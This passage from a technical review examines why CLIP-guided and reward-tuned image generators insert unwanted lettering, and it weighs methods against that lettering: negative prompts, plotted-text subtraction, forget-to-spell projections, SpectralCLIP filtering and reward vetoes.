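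They also tested the judges on 202 pairs of pictures, each with one clean picture and one with visible defects. The CLIP-based preference model scored the clean picture higher in 108 pairs, barely better than chance. The object detector gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. If a judge misses defects such as an extra arm, the generator has many ways to raise its reward without adding text. Training on human preferences may also make a CLIP-based judge reward stray captions less, though the paper doesn't test that.

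Unrequested text did appear in Ban, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards*. They fine-tuned FLUX.2-dev, a much larger and newer generator than Stable Diffusion 1.4, with three rewards:

- A preference model, trained on about five million human votes between pairs of pictures, scored general appeal.
- A vision-language model answered yes-or-no questions about whether the picture contained what the prompt asked for, about 18 per prompt on average.
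- The same vision-language model checked for unwanted additions, but only for prompts that called for strict adherence.

The team then examined 205 failures of the best resulting model and found two recurring problems: pictures that should have looked like illustrations drifted toward photorealism, and pictures contained garbled or unrequested text. In one example, the prompt asked for no writing, but the fine-tuned generator covered a napkin in meaningless strings. The paper doesn't give a count for each problem.

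This supports the explanation less than the turtles do. Ban and colleagues don't describe the text as the prompt's words, and garbled strings would be a poor way to get a high score from a judge that checks whether the picture contains the right objects. They attribute the text to "some reward models" without saying which features of the pictures those models scored highly. People may simply have voted for detailed pictures, some of which contained writing, and the preference model may have learned to reward things that look like writing.

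To suppress the text, the team had the vision-language model look for it in each picture and used the answer as a veto. If $z$ is the normalized preference reward, and $v$ is 1 when the detector finds a problem and 0 otherwise, the reward becomes

$$\bar z=z-v\,\max(z,0)$$

A picture with stray text and a preference reward of 1.2 gets 0 instead, while one with a reward of −0.5 keeps that reward. A picture without stray text gets no bonus, so the generator can't raise its reward just by satisfying the detector. The veto applies only where the problem conflicts with the prompt, so it doesn't lower the reward for a shop sign that the user asked for.

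Ban and colleagues compared the veto with a version that rewarded the generator directly for passing the detectors. A language model, Gemini, chose between each fine-tuned generator's pictures and those of the original FLUX.2-dev. The generator trained with the veto won 63.5% of these comparisons, and the one trained with the direct reward won 52.6%.

Training without any detectors did about as well overall, at 64.2%, but clean text was the reason for 9% of the wins with the veto and only 3% without it. The two versions also failed on different prompts, and averaging their weights gave the best result, 66.0%. Each version was trained only once, and the figures measure overall preference, not how much stray text the veto removed.

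One comparison method in the paper brings back CLIP's similarity score as a reward, along with two preference models based on CLIP and, at one stage, a reward for rendering text. Its pictures beat the original generator's only 29.0% of the time. The win rate doesn't show whether lettering in the pictures contributed to that result.

With a second generator, Ideogram 4, Ban and colleagues had the opposite problem. Fine-tuning damaged its ability to write the text that prompts asked for, so they added a reward for legible writing. A vision-language model transcribes all the text in the picture without seeing the prompt. Each requested phrase then earns

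$$0.5\times\text{exact}+0.3\times\text{partial}+0.2\times\text{recall}$$

The exact term is 1 if the phrase appears word for word anywhere in the transcription, the partial term measures how similar the strings are, and the recall term is the share of the phrase's words that appear. The exact and recall terms don't fall if the picture also contains other writing, so neither would penalize a generator for writing the same phrase several times. The team reports no clear reward hacking with Ideogram 4. The reward leaves out prompts that ask for no text, so it doesn't reward adding text to those pictures.

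## What practitioners did to keep words out

People who ran the 2021 notebooks couldn't retrain CLIP, but they could change the prompt, the loss, the starting picture and the number of steps, and often switch to a different CLIP model. They mostly worked on the prompt. In the supplement to their paper, Crowson and colleagues write that users strongly preferred rewording a prompt to changing the algorithm, which is unsurprising since many of them did not program.

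### Negative prompts

Many notebooks let users enter several phrases at once and give each one a weight. The loss is then a weighted sum of distances. If $u$ is the picture's embedding and $v_i$ is the embedding of a phrase with weight $w_i$,

$$L=\sum_i w_i\,d(u,v_i)$$

Here $d$ is the squared spherical distance that Crowson and colleagues use for a single prompt, averaged over the cutouts as before. To lower the loss, the optimizer moves the latent code $z$ in the direction

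$$-\nabla_z L=-\sum_i w_i\,\nabla_z d(u,v_i)$$

Giving a phrase a negative weight reverses the sign of its term, so the gradient pushes the picture away from the phrase instead of toward it.

Users typed a colon and the weight after the phrase. *Primary settings*, part of the documentation for the program pixray, gives the format as phrase, weight and stopping value, with a vertical bar between phrases. To keep writing out of the yeti picture, a user might have entered `yeti taking a selfie | text:-0.3`.

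According to the documentation, users often combined the stopping value with a negative weight, because a picture can most easily avoid resembling something by having no recognizable content at all. This can happen because the distance is half the squared angle, $\theta^2/2$, so its slope is $\theta$. The push away from "text" has a strength of 1.34 at 77 degrees and 1.57 at 90 degrees. It therefore doesn't fade as the writing disappears, and it can keep changing the picture after the last letter is gone.

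### The remade "Hashtag" drawing

CLIPDraw gives the clearest published example of using a negative prompt to reduce the text in a picture. Its original drawing for "Hashtag" had the word written all over it. Frans and colleagues ran the prompt again from the same random curves but penalized similarity to the phrase "Words and text", with a weight of 0.3 against 1 for the prompt. The new drawing had fewer words and, in their place, faces like those people post on social media.

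CLIPDraw uses cosine similarity instead of the spherical distance, which makes the effect of the penalty easy to write down. With all embeddings scaled to length 1, and $n$ as the embedding of "Words and text", the program maximizes

$$u\cdot v-0.3\,u\cdot n=u\cdot(v-0.3\,n)$$

The negative prompt slightly changes the optimizer's target. Suppose that adding letters would raise the match with "hashtag" by 0.05 and the match with "Words and text" by 0.10, while adding faces would raise the match with "hashtag" by 0.04 and leave the other unchanged. Without the penalty, letters raise the score more than faces do. With a penalty of 0.3 times the match with "Words and text", letters raise the score by only 0.05 − 0.03 = 0.02, while faces still raise it by 0.04. CLIPDraw has a fixed number of curves, and a curve used for a cheek can't also be used for an H, so this difference could be enough to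 turn much of the lettering into faces.

These numbers are invented, but the arithmetic may also explain why some words remained. At a weight of 0.3, letters lower the total score only if they raise the match with "Words and text" more than 3.3 times as much as they raise the match with the prompt. Below that ratio, adding letters still raises the score, though by less than it would without the penalty.

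Both runs start from the same curves, so this is a better comparison than most of the evidence on suppressing letters. It still isn't a controlled test, because CLIPDraw also chooses its crops and perspective shifts at random, and two runs with the same curves and prompts can come out differently. Frans and colleagues picked the pair to illustrate the effect and did not count words across many drawings. A hashtag is made of text, so the version with faces isn't obviously the better picture of it.

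Two other pairs in the paper suggest that a negative prompt can remove things other than writing, including things that belong in the picture. Penalizing "many sailboats" reduced a fleet to a single boat. Penalizing "Purple" and "Red" turned a purple and red torii gate mostly green, although real torii gates are very often red.

Frans and colleagues report that many negative prompts had a "negligible effect" and that it was hard to find any that worked consistently. They also looked for a negative prompt, such as "a low-quality drawing", that would improve every drawing, but didn't find one. In a blog post, they say the method succeeded in "a few situations".

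One possible reason for the failures with letters is that "text" describes what writing looks like in general. The top-right corner of the yeti drawing has shapes that only resemble letters. CLIP might match such shapes partly to "Yeti" but only weakly to "text", so the penalty would have little effect on them. A user could increase the penalty's weight, but this also strengthens every other association of the phrase, perhaps including paper, screens and plain backgrounds.

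### When the prompt and the penalty conflict

Unlimited Dream Co.'s *Writing good VQGAN+CLIP prompts part two* is a user's guide to putting artists' names in prompts. It says that unwanted features of an artist's work, such as writing and faces, can carry over into the picture. It suggests using a zero or negative weight to prevent this, but warns that this doesn't always work.

The guide's examples involve faces. In a floral picture "by William Morris", heads that looked like Morris began to appear. Adding `face:-1` left objects that were half head and half flower, with blank patches in place of faces. That weight is more than three times as strong as CLIPDraw's 0.3, and it still failed, presumably because the rest of the prompt kept rewarding anything that resembled Morris. A negative weight on writing might similarly leave a sign covered in scribble.

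In a weighted sum, a phrase with a weight of zero adds nothing to the loss or the gradient, so the suggested `face:0` should have no effect unless the notebook treats zero as a special case. Users who saw an improvement after adding it may have seen ordinary variation between runs.

### Subtracting a picture of the words

A negative prompt can't easily name the word the user wants to keep out. Penalizing "yeti" would also work against drawing the yeti itself, and even "the word yeti" probably has an embedding close to that of "yeti". One program avoided this problem by penalizing a picture of the prompt's text instead of a phrase.

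Aphantasia, a program by the media artist and theoretical physicist Vadim Epstein (whose work is discussed in Right Click Save's *CLIP Art and the New Aesthetics of AI*), has no trained generator. By default it builds a picture from waves of different frequencies and adjusts their strengths to improve CLIP's score, so nothing in it favors natural-looking images over lettering. The instructions in RKelln's copy of *Aphantasia* refer to the stray letters as "graffiti" and describe a setting, `--notext`, that is meant to remove them "by subtracting plotted text prompt". The recommended starting value is about 0.1.

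The instructions don't give the calculation. The natural reading is that the program draws the prompt as an image of text, runs it through CLIP's image encoder to get an embedding $w$, and maximizes

$$u\cdot v-\lambda\,u\cdot w$$

where $\lambda$ is the value the user chose. A picture then loses points for resembling the written prompt, whatever else is in it.

Word-matching tests by Materzyńska and colleagues indicate that $w$ contains some of the word's meaning as well as its spelling. The danger is that subtracting the written word "playground" also removes a little information about what playgrounds look like.

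In the earlier playground example, the photograph and the picture of the word each had a similarity of 0.3 with the caption. If they have nothing else in common, their similarity with each other is 0.09, which gives a rough idea of the size of the effect:

| Weight on the plotted text | Score for a photograph of a playground | Score for a picture of the word |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| 0.1 | 0.291 | 0.200 |
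| 1 | 0.210 | −0.700 |

At the recommended weight of 0.1, the written word loses a third of its value and the photograph loses 3%. At a weight of 1, the photograph loses 30%. If these numbers are roughly right, 0.1 is a sensible starting weight.

They probably overstate the penalty on letters, though, because the last column describes a picture identical to the plotted text. Letters that grow out of fur or leaves look much less like that text, so the penalty on them would be smaller. The method may also work less well on long prompts. If the program plots the whole sentence, a lone "yeti" in the corner resembles only a small part of what the program subtracts, and the published examples are mostly isolated words and fragments. The method seems best suited to prompts of one or two words, which also seem the most likely to produce letters.

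The instructions list `--notext` among experimental tricks with "less definite effects" and include no comparison of results with and without it. Materzyńska and colleagues tried more carefully to remove the spelling and keep the meaning, using learned projections, which the next section covers.

### Distorting the cutouts more

Another Aphantasia setting, `--transform`, applies augmentations to the views that CLIP scores. According to the same instructions, it inhibits fragmented pictures and "graffiti". It slows the program, but the instructions recommend it and don't class it as experimental.

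This is a problem for the argument that letters should survive augmentation because a tilted or enlarged word is still legible. The two could both be true if a distortion leaves words legible but lowers the average gain from writing by more than it lowers the gain from drawing. Mirror images would do this, as would distortions strong enough to blur small letters. The instructions don't specify which distortions the setting applies, so we can't check whether it includes either of these.

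Aphantasia scores many separate crops of the picture whether or not this setting is on, so the claim is about adding distortions to those crops, not about whether cropping itself encourages or discourages words. The claim comes from one program's documentation, without example pictures, but it presumably reflects the developer's experience of many runs. It is the only direct statement by a practitioner about augmentation and letters in these sources.

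### Stopping early and starting again

Unlimited Dream Co. recommends stopping the run before unwanted faces and writing appear, because they get steadily worse the longer the run continues. That worsening is consistent with the default loss, which keeps rewarding additions after the main subject is in place.

Practitioners disagreed about how much a user would lose by stopping early. According to pixray's *Primary settings*, the basic layout is visible after 30 iterations, the picture may not change much after 100, and iterations beyond 300 have minimal effect. Schölzel found that 500 steps mostly gave good pictures. Roboflow (2021), a computer-vision company that experimented with VQGAN+CLIP, put the point of diminishing returns at around 2,000. They used different programs and settings, and probably had different ideas of a finished picture. A user who stopped at 150 iterations would lose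 little by pixray's figures but a good deal of detail by Roboflow's.

Roboflow also found that a picture's composition settled very early. If a picture didn't look promising by about iteration 100, it advised abandoning the run and starting again with a new random seed or prompt. Its runs of 1,500 iterations took about 22 minutes, so an abandoned attempt took about a minute and a half.

Roboflow's advice to restart was about composition in general, but it should also help with letters if, as seems likely, they grow from random marks that already look a little like writing, because a new seed gives different marks. If a prompt produces letters in three runs out of ten, the chance of getting them in three independent runs in a row is 0.3³, or under 3%. Restarting would help much less for a nonsense string like "vfnpcd". It also can't help with letters that appear only late in a run, unless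 the user is willing to wait for them.

### Painting over the letters

A user who liked everything in a picture except the writing could stop the run, paint over the letters in an image editor, and start a new run from the edited picture. In pixray, the setting for this is `init_image`, described in *Image control settings*. By default, the program lays noise over the starting image. The image can also fade when users repeatedly feed results back in, unless they make it fully opaque.

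Editing out the letters doesn't change the loss, so writing in the same place would still raise the CLIP score. The added noise also supplies new marks that letters can form from. The rest of the picture can change too. When Roboflow started VQGAN+CLIP from people's drawings, the results drifted from the originals unless the prompt was much more descriptive.

Pixray had two other tools that a user could adapt to keep one area free of writing:

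- An overlay places a chosen image on top of the picture at regular intervals. With the default interval of 10 iterations, the documentation suggests an opacity of about 50 to 100 out of 255. A patch of plain sky at that opacity would reduce the contrast of any letters beneath it by roughly 20% to 40% each time.
- "Spot prompts" use a black-and-white mask to show different parts of the picture to different prompts. If the only prompt for the top-right corner were "grey sky", writing "yeti" there would no longer pay off, much as in *CLIP-CLOP*'s collages.

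The documentation presents these as ways to control colour and layout and doesn't mention lettering. Both would also require the user to know in advance where the letters would form.

### Rewording the prompt

Some phrases that people added to improve a picture may have brought in text. Users often added "unreal engine", the name of software for making video games, to get a more polished look. When Roboflow tried "raccoon driving a tractor | trending on artstation | unreal engine", the picture became more vibrant but fitted the subject less well, and it contained odd walls and text.

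Roboflow doesn't say what the text spelled. It could have been an attempt at the prompt's words, or text that CLIP associates with game screenshots and promotional images. Either way, the remedy is to remove the phrase or reduce its share of the loss. With equal weights, the two style phrases in that prompt account for two-thirds of the loss. Roboflow got a better match from "raccoon | driving | tractor | raccoon driving a tractor | unreal engine", in which style accounts for only a fifth, but doesn't say whether the text went away. Splitting the subject into single words also seems risky, because each word becomes a separate target that an image could match by containing just that word in writing.

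Unlimited Dream Co. suggests replacing "by Georges Seurat" with "in the style of Georges Seurat" when the first wording has unwanted effects. This might make CLIP less likely to guide the image toward a portrait of Seurat, but it does less to discourage the letters of his name, which both versions contain. Describing the style without the name, for instance as dots of pure colour, would leave no distinctive name for the optimizer to draw, though it might also give a weaker imitation of Seurat.

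### Changing or combining CLIP models

Pixray let users choose among six of the CLIP models OpenAI released, four with ResNet image encoders and two with vision transformers. According to *Fine settings*, the program's higher quality levels typically use three or four at once. Using a single model saves graphics memory but may make the picture worse.

Combining models works well against adversarial noise, because a pattern that exploits one network often has no effect on another. It does little to keep words out if all the models recognise written text. When three models each reward the word "yeti", averaging their gradients preserves that reward. Fort and Whitaker guided their images with three CLIP models and still added a negative prompt to prevent written words.

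Switching to a model that was worse at recognizing text would have made more sense, but users had little information for choosing one. Pixray's documentation doesn't cover whether any of the six wrote more than the others, and there seems to be no reliable comparison by practitioners. Lin and colleagues' text-free model, the obvious candidate, came out in 2023, after most people had moved on to other generators.

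### Penalizing text in a drawing game

Roboflow had run into the same problem before it tried VQGAN+CLIP. Its online game, paint.wtf, gave players a prompt to draw and ranked the drawings by CLIP's similarity score. Players could raise their scores by writing text in their drawings. Nelson (2023), one of the company's founders, explains in the talk *120k players in a week* that the game penalized handwritten text to stop this.

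The highest similarity score among more than 100,000 submissions was 0.460, for a drawing of a Utah hunting licence that Roboflow penalized for using text. The best drawing without text, an elephant on top of a house, scored 0.441. The gap doesn't measure how much the writing helped, because the drawings had different prompts and a hunting licence is supposed to have writing on it. For the prompt about a raccoon on a tractor, the best human drawing scored 0.425 and VQGAN+CLIP scored 0.564. Roboflow attributes the difference to the optimizer using the same model that judged the result.

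The game's penalty applied to finished drawings. A notebook user could similarly have made several pictures and discarded any that contained writing, checking by eye or with a text-recognition program. This would have been slow, because each picture took several minutes, but it wouldn't have distorted the pictures that remained.

### Cost, side effects and evidence

| Method | Cost | Likely side effects | Evidence that it reduces letters |
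|---|---|---|---|
| Negative prompt | Almost none | Can remove wanted features or leave blank patches | One pair of drawings from the same start; frequent failures in the same paper |
| Subtracting plotted text | One extra embedding to compare | May weaken the subject at high weights | A setting that its own instructions call experimental |
| More distortion of cutouts | Slower runs | None reported | One program's documentation |
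| Stopping early | Saves time | Less detail | One guide's advice, with faces as its examples |
| New random seed | About 90 seconds per abandoned run | Loses the old composition | Advice about composition only |
| Editing and restarting | Manual work | Letters may return; the picture may drift | No documented case |
| Rewording | Another run | Changes the style | One report of text with an added style phrase |
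| Several CLIP models | More memory | None reported | None; a later system with three models still used a negative prompt |

A user in 2021 would probably have done best to try a few seeds and drop any style phrases before changing the loss. Both were easy, and neither pushed the optimizer away from anything the user wanted. A mild negative prompt was worth trying next, with a starting weight nearer 0.3 than 1.

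## Removing spelling from the embedding

A negative prompt leaves CLIP's reward for a written word in place and adds a penalty that may offset it. Materzyńska and colleagues tried to remove the reward itself. They left CLIP unchanged and trained a matrix, $W$, that converts each 512-number embedding into a shorter list of numbers. They trained one version, forget-to-spell, to keep information about what a picture shows and discard information about what is written in it, and another, learn-to-spell, to do the opposite.

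### What the matrix learned from

Each training example has five parts:

- a photograph from ImageNet
- a text label, made of "an image of" and the name of the photograph's category
- a string of three to ten letters, which is an English word half the time and random letters the other half
- a picture of that string on a white background
- the same photograph with the string printed on it

The team picked the string without regard to the photograph, so a goldfish might have "ladder" printed across it. CLIP computes embeddings for all five parts, and the training then compares six pairs of them:

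| Pair | What the two have in common | Learn-to-spell | Forget-to-spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photograph and label | Object | Push apart | Pull together |
| Photograph with string, and label | Object | Push apart | Pull together |
| Photograph with and without string | Scene | Push apart | Pull together |
| Picture of string, and string | Letters | Pull together | Push apart |
| Photograph with string, and picture of string | Letters | Pull together | Push apart |
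| Photograph with string, and string | Letters | Pull together | Push apart |

Every pair has its own contrastive loss, of the kind that trained CLIP. In a batch of $n=128$ examples, let $a_i$ and $b_i$ be the two projected embeddings from example $i$, scaled to length 1, and let $\tau$ be a constant that sets how sharply the loss distinguishes good matches from bad ones. The loss is

$$\ell=-\frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left[\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_i\cdot b_j/\tau}}+\log\frac{e^{a_i\cdot b_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{a_j\cdot b_i/\tau}}\right]$$

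A low value means that each item is easy to match with its partner among the 128 candidates. Forget-to-spell minimizes the three losses for objects and scenes and maximizes the three for letters:

$$L_{\text{forget}}=\sum_{\text{visual}}\ell-\sum_{\text{letters}}\ell+\gamma\,\|I-WW^{\top}\|$$

Learn-to-spell swaps the signs of the two sums. The last term, with $\gamma=0.5$, is a penalty that keeps $W$ close to orthogonal.

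Each final matrix uses four of the six losses, which worked better than using all six. The forget-to-spell matrix uses the three visual losses and one letter loss, and the learn-to-spell matrix uses the three letter losses and one visual loss. Training took a single pass through ImageNet. The final forget-to-spell matrix contains 131,072 numbers, a tiny fraction of the number in CLIP.

### What the orthogonality penalty does

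For the penalty to reach zero, $W$ must have $k$ rows of 512 numbers, all of length 1 and at right angles to one another. Multiplying an embedding by such a matrix picks out its components in a $k$-dimensional subspace, without stretching any of them. For a picture's embedding $u$ and a prompt's embedding $v$,

$$(Wu)\cdot(Wv)=u_S\cdot v_S$$

where $u_S$ and $v_S$ are the parts of the two embeddings that lie in the subspace. If $k$ is 512, the matrix only rotates the space and no cosine similarity changes. The team tried this size and got nearly the same accuracy as with plain CLIP. An orthogonal $W$ can therefore remove spelling only by discarding dimensions, and the training decides which ones.

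For learn-to-spell, Materzyńska and colleagues tried from 32 to 512 dimensions in steps of 32, and 64 worked best for matching pictures of nonsense strings to the right string. For forget-to-spell, they chose 256 dimensions, which worked best for matching a photograph with a string on it to the same photograph without one.

The table gives the results on held-out data. For the matching tests, the candidates were 20,258 strings or photographs.

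| Test | Plain CLIP | Learn-to-spell | Forget-to-spell |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classify photographs | 56.72% | 0.19% | 50.37% |
| Classify photographs with a string added | 33.04% | 0.13% | 40.62% |
| Match pictures of real words to the words | 76.27% | 91.89% | 1.39% |
| Match pictures of nonsense strings to the strings | 61.88% | 88.15% | 0.09% |
| Match photographs with a real word added to the originals | 89.97% | 1.21% | 97.84% |

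Learn-to-spell recognized written words better than plain CLIP, although it used only part of the same embedding. The discarded dimensions evidently interfered with word recognition.

Forget-to-spell lost about 6 points on ordinary photographs and gained about 8 on photographs with added text. It still scored about 10 points lower with the text than without it. Some of that gap may exist because the text covers part of the object, rather than because the model reads it.

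Forget-to-spell retained a little information about letters. Its scores for matching words were very low, but guessing would succeed only about 0.005% of the time. It did about 280 times better than chance on real words and 18 times better on nonsense words.

Training the matrix only to pull the three visual pairs together removed most of the reading, even though no loss term penalized it. Matching of real words fell from 76.27% to 8.47%, and accuracy on ordinary photographs was 51.52%. The drop in word matching makes sense, because a matrix that gives a photograph nearly the same embedding with and without a printed string has to discard most of the string's content. Adding the letter loss reduced word matching to 1.39% and lowered accuracy on photographs by about one more point.

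The orthogonality penalty mattered much more. Without it, forget-to-spell classified only 12.89% of ordinary photographs correctly and matched fewer than a third of photographs with added strings to their originals. An unconstrained matrix can stretch a few directions and shrink the rest, which would make many different embeddings similar.

### Projecting inside the VQGAN+CLIP loop

To use the matrix in VQGAN+CLIP, the program multiplies both embeddings by $W$ before it compares them. The optimizer then maximizes

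$$\cos(Wu,Wv)=\frac{(Wu)\cdot(Wv)}{\|Wu\|\,\|Wv\|}$$

and the rest of the loop stays the same. If a change to the picture moves $u$ only in the discarded dimensions, $Wu$ does not change, so the gradient in those directions is exactly zero.

Suppose an embedding had three numbers, two for appearance and one for spelling. Let the prompt be $(0.8,\,0,\,0.6)$ and a picture without writing be $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0)$. Their cosine similarity is 0.48. Writing the word in the picture changes its embedding to $(0.6,\,0.8,\,0.5)$ and raises the similarity to 0.70. After the projection removes the third number, the similarity is 0.60 with or without the word. The real matrix can't separate appearance from spelling so neatly, and a written word presumably also changes some of the numbers that the matrix keeps.

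In this example, the projection keeps letters from affecting the optimizer's score. Unlike a negative prompt, it doesn't penalize letters, so the optimizer isn't pushed to erase one that forms by accident.

A small change to the program would supply one, by projecting only the prompt and leaving the picture's embedding at full length. The word in the example would then lower the similarity from 0.60 to 0.54, because it would make the picture's vector longer without bringing it closer to the target. Nobody seems to have tried this.

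### What happened to the pictures

For "peas", "time", "focus" and "police", VQGAN+CLIP with forget-to-spell drew the things without the letters. With learn-to-spell, it produced imperfect but legible lettering.

In the count of 2,000 pictures per model, learn-to-spell's hit rate was reported as 25.43% higher than plain CLIP's and 54.92% higher than forget-to-spell's. If those figures are percentage points, forget-to-spell's hit rate was about 29 points lower than plain CLIP's.

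The arithmetic doesn't quite work, however. Each picture is 0.05% of a set of 2,000, so the difference between two such rates should be a multiple of 0.05 percentage points, and neither published figure is. The team may have counted detected words instead of pictures, or combined the results in some other way. Relative differences fit even less well, because forget-to-spell would then have nearly half as many hits as learn-to-spell, which is hard to reconcile with the rate "close to 0%" that the paper appears to report for forget-to-spell. The most likely reading, though not a certain one, is therefore a drop of about 29 percentage points, from roughly 29% to almost nothing.

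The models differed more on real words than on nonsense strings, which Materzyńska and colleagues again attributed to the nonsense strings having no visual meaning. For such a prompt, any spelling information left after the projection may be the clearest signal the generator has to follow.

The count probably also overstates how clean the pictures were. Forget-to-spell's pictures still contained texture that looked like writing, though it resembled Asian scripts more than the Latin alphabet. Such marks can't count as hits, because a hit needs two letters from the prompt. All the strings in the training data used Latin letters, so the matrix may discard information about which letters a picture contains but keep some about whether it contains writing at all. The paper acknowledges that some prompts were still readable in the pictures and that others left a few letters.

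Without the orthogonality penalty, the pictures made with forget-to-spell all showed the same red pattern, as one would expect if the matrix gave different prompts nearly the same target. Learn-to-spell produced 17.5% more text detections with the penalty than without it.

The experiment didn't measure whether the pictures were as good in other respects. The team wrote that it generated images to inspect the projections, not to improve image generation. But in her doctoral thesis, *Steering Vision at Scale*, Materzyńska (2025) lists improved image generation among the method's uses. The thesis also covers a later technique that uses an unwanted concept's name and negative prompts to remove the concept from diffusion models.

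### Typographic attacks and the cost outside ImageNet

The team also photographed 20 objects with misleading written labels. Plain CLIP identified the object correctly in 49.4% of the photographs, and forget-to-spell did so in 77.2%. The paper's text gives the number of photographs as 180, but a caption gives it as 200. The correct number must be 180, because 89 and 139 correct answers out of 180 give these percentages and no whole numbers out of 200 do. The team had trained the matrix only on computer-printed strings, so its success with photographed labels suggests that it learned something fairly general about writing.

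Wang and colleagues later tested forget-to-spell on more datasets and found that it reduced accuracy more than the ImageNet results had suggested. Average accuracy across ten collections of ordinary images fell from 61.59% to 49.50%, and accuracy on Food101, a collection of photographs of dishes, fell from 84.13% to 55.01%. When Wang's team printed the names of wrong categories on the images, forget-to-spell raised the ten-collection average by only about 3 points, and on Food101 it did worse than plain CLIP. It helped most on Materzyńska's photographs, where accuracy rose from 45.56% to 77.78%. On two other sets of photographed attacks, accuracy rose by 5 and 11 points.

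A likely reason is that the matrix learned from ImageNet's categories which dimensions to keep. Telling one dish from another may depend on dimensions that matter little for those categories. This is a drawback for image generation because people typed prompts about almost anything. A user who asked for a bowl of ramen might get a picture without letters, but the ramen might also be less distinct.

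### What linear separation shows about CLIP

Forget-to-spell shows that a single matrix can remove most of the spelling information from CLIP's final embedding while keeping most of the visual information, so the two are largely linearly separable.

The added matrix separated the spelling of a pictured word from the meaning of a natural scene, using only the output of CLIP's frozen image encoder. *Emergence of Text Readability in Vision Language Models* (2025) attributes this ability to the encoder itself. But information can be separable in a network's output even if the network never separated it internally. If a network outputs $p+q$ and $p-q$, adding the two and halving the result recovers $p$, even if no part of the network ever computed $p$ by itself. Spelling could likewise be separable in CLIP's output without CLIP having a distinct reading module. The evidence that certain parts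 of the encoder specialize in text comes from the attention-head experiments.

The chosen sizes also don't divide the embedding into a reading part and a seeing part. If 64 dimensions held all the spelling information, a matrix could discard those and keep the other 448, but forget-to-spell worked best when it discarded 256. Some spelling information probably lies outside the 64 dimensions that are best for reading. The lost accuracy on ordinary photographs could mean that spelling and visual information overlap, but discarding half of any embedding might also reduce accuracy. The paper reports no comparison with a random 256-dimensional subspace, which would help distinguish these explanations.

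On IIIT5K, a collection of cropped photographs of words, plain CLIP picked the right word from 1,772 candidates 63.00% of the time, compared with 63.20% for a learn-to-spell matrix with 128 dimensions. A quarter of the dimensions was therefore enough to preserve CLIP's ability to read real signs and labels. Learn-to-spell's large improvement on computer-printed strings did not carry over to these photographs, so part of that gain was probably specific to the way the team drew the training strings.

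### A filter tested in guided synthesis

Xu, Xing and colleagues (2023), in *SpectralCLIP*, tested another way of changing the embedding in systems that follow CLIP's gradient. Most of their experiments used CLIPstyler, which trains a network to repaint a photograph in a style described by a phrase. Given the phrase "pop art", CLIPstyler scattered the word "pop" over the picture and added red lips and faces.

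Their filter works on the outputs of CLIP's vision transformer before the program compares the picture with the prompt. In ViT-B/32, these outputs are 49 patch vectors and the CLS token. The filter treats the 50 vectors as a sequence, splits each dimension into waves of different frequencies, deletes certain frequencies and converts the rest back into vectors. The program then uses the altered CLS token as the picture's embedding.

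The mildest version deletes the two lowest frequencies. Working through the formula with the CLS token as $v_0$ and the patches as $v_1$ to $v_{49}$ gives approximately

$$\hat v_0=0.94\,v_0-\sum_{i=1}^{49}\left[0.02+0.04\cos\frac{\pi(i+\frac12)}{50}\right]v_i$$

The filter subtracts a weighted average of the patches from the CLS token. The patches come in reading order, so the weights run from about 0.06 for the top of the picture to −0.02 for the bottom. The subtraction should reduce the influence of content that many patches share, such as a word repeated all over the image, which may explain why the filter works. Xu and colleagues describe it differently, saying that artifacts are fairly large structures that occupy particular frequencies.

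The SpectralCLIP paper also ran CLIPstyler with forget-to-spell, a second test of the projection in gradient-guided synthesis. Forget-to-spell reduced the written words but not the stray faces and objects. This is expected, since the matrix learned to keep visual content, which includes faces. SpectralCLIP reduced both. In a study with 30 participants, about 55% preferred SpectralCLIP's pictures for overall quality and about three-quarters preferred them for being free of artifacts. Participants chose between all three methods (Xu, 2025, *On Language as an Interface for Controlling Image Generation*).

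This doesn't establish that SpectralCLIP writes fewer words than forget-to-spell, because the question about artifacts also covered faces and objects. SpectralCLIP had an advantage too, since the team picked the best of several filters for each style after seeing the results, whereas forget-to-spell uses one fixed matrix for everything.

Xu and colleagues also used learn-to-spell in their evaluation, to measure how strongly a picture contained the written style phrase. SpectralCLIP lowered that score. This kind of measure can register warped letters that a text-recognition program would miss, but it doesn't measure whether a person would notice them.

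The filter also worked with VQGAN+CLIP. In the published examples, words appear in the pictures made with the ordinary embedding but not in those made with the filtered one. The team changed only the picture's embedding in the loss, but reported no count of pictures with and without writing.

### Feeding separated features to a generator

In more recent work, researchers have mostly tested separated features by giving them to a diffusion model as input. CLIP encodes an image, a program edits the embedding, and the generator makes a new picture from the result. No gradient passes from CLIP to the picture, so the process does not search for letters that would raise the CLIP score.

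*Zero-Shot Visual Concept Blending Without Text Guidance* (Makino, Yamaguchi and Sakai, 2025) transfers a style or some other shared feature from two reference images by finding individual numbers that are nearly equal in both projected embeddings and copying them into a third image's embedding. The paper cites Materzyńska's projection as evidence that single dimensions of a projected embedding can carry distinct meanings. That projection doesn't support so strong a claim, because rotating the output of $W$ would leave every cosine similarity and the orthogonality penalty unchanged. Its individual numbers are therefore arbitrary, and only the subspace as a whole has a meaning. The method may still work, since it uses a different projection and isn't meant to remove words.

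Wang and colleagues' mirror method does aim to separate words from objects. Let $X$ be an image's embedding and $X^f$ that of its mirror image. The mask $M^v$ is 1 for each number that keeps its sign when the image is flipped and 0 for the others, and $M^t$ is the reverse. The visual and textual features are

$$X_v=X^f+X\odot M^v$$

$$X_t=X\odot M^t+(X-X^f)\odot M^v$$

where $\odot$ multiplies the lists number by number. The team gave these features to Stable unCLIP, a version of Stable Diffusion that makes variations of an image from its CLIP embedding, and left the text prompt empty.

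The generator could turn the ordinary embedding of an apple labelled "earphones" into the logo of Apple Inc. with meaningless lettering, and that of a cat labelled "dog" into a mixture of the two animals. The visual features gave an apple and a cat without the lettering, and the textual features gave pictures full of text. The separation was incomplete. Wang and colleagues point out examples where this affected the generated pictures, but they don't report how often lettering remained.

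On recognition tests, the mirror method has a clear advantage over forget-to-spell. It needs no training, and its average accuracy on the ten ordinary collections was 61.95%, slightly above plain CLIP's. But Wang's team did not try it in gradient-guided synthesis, and there is reason to think it would fail there. The visual features include the embedding of the flipped picture, in which mirror writing reads normally, so an optimizer following their gradient could raise its score for the word "yeti" by writing it backwards.
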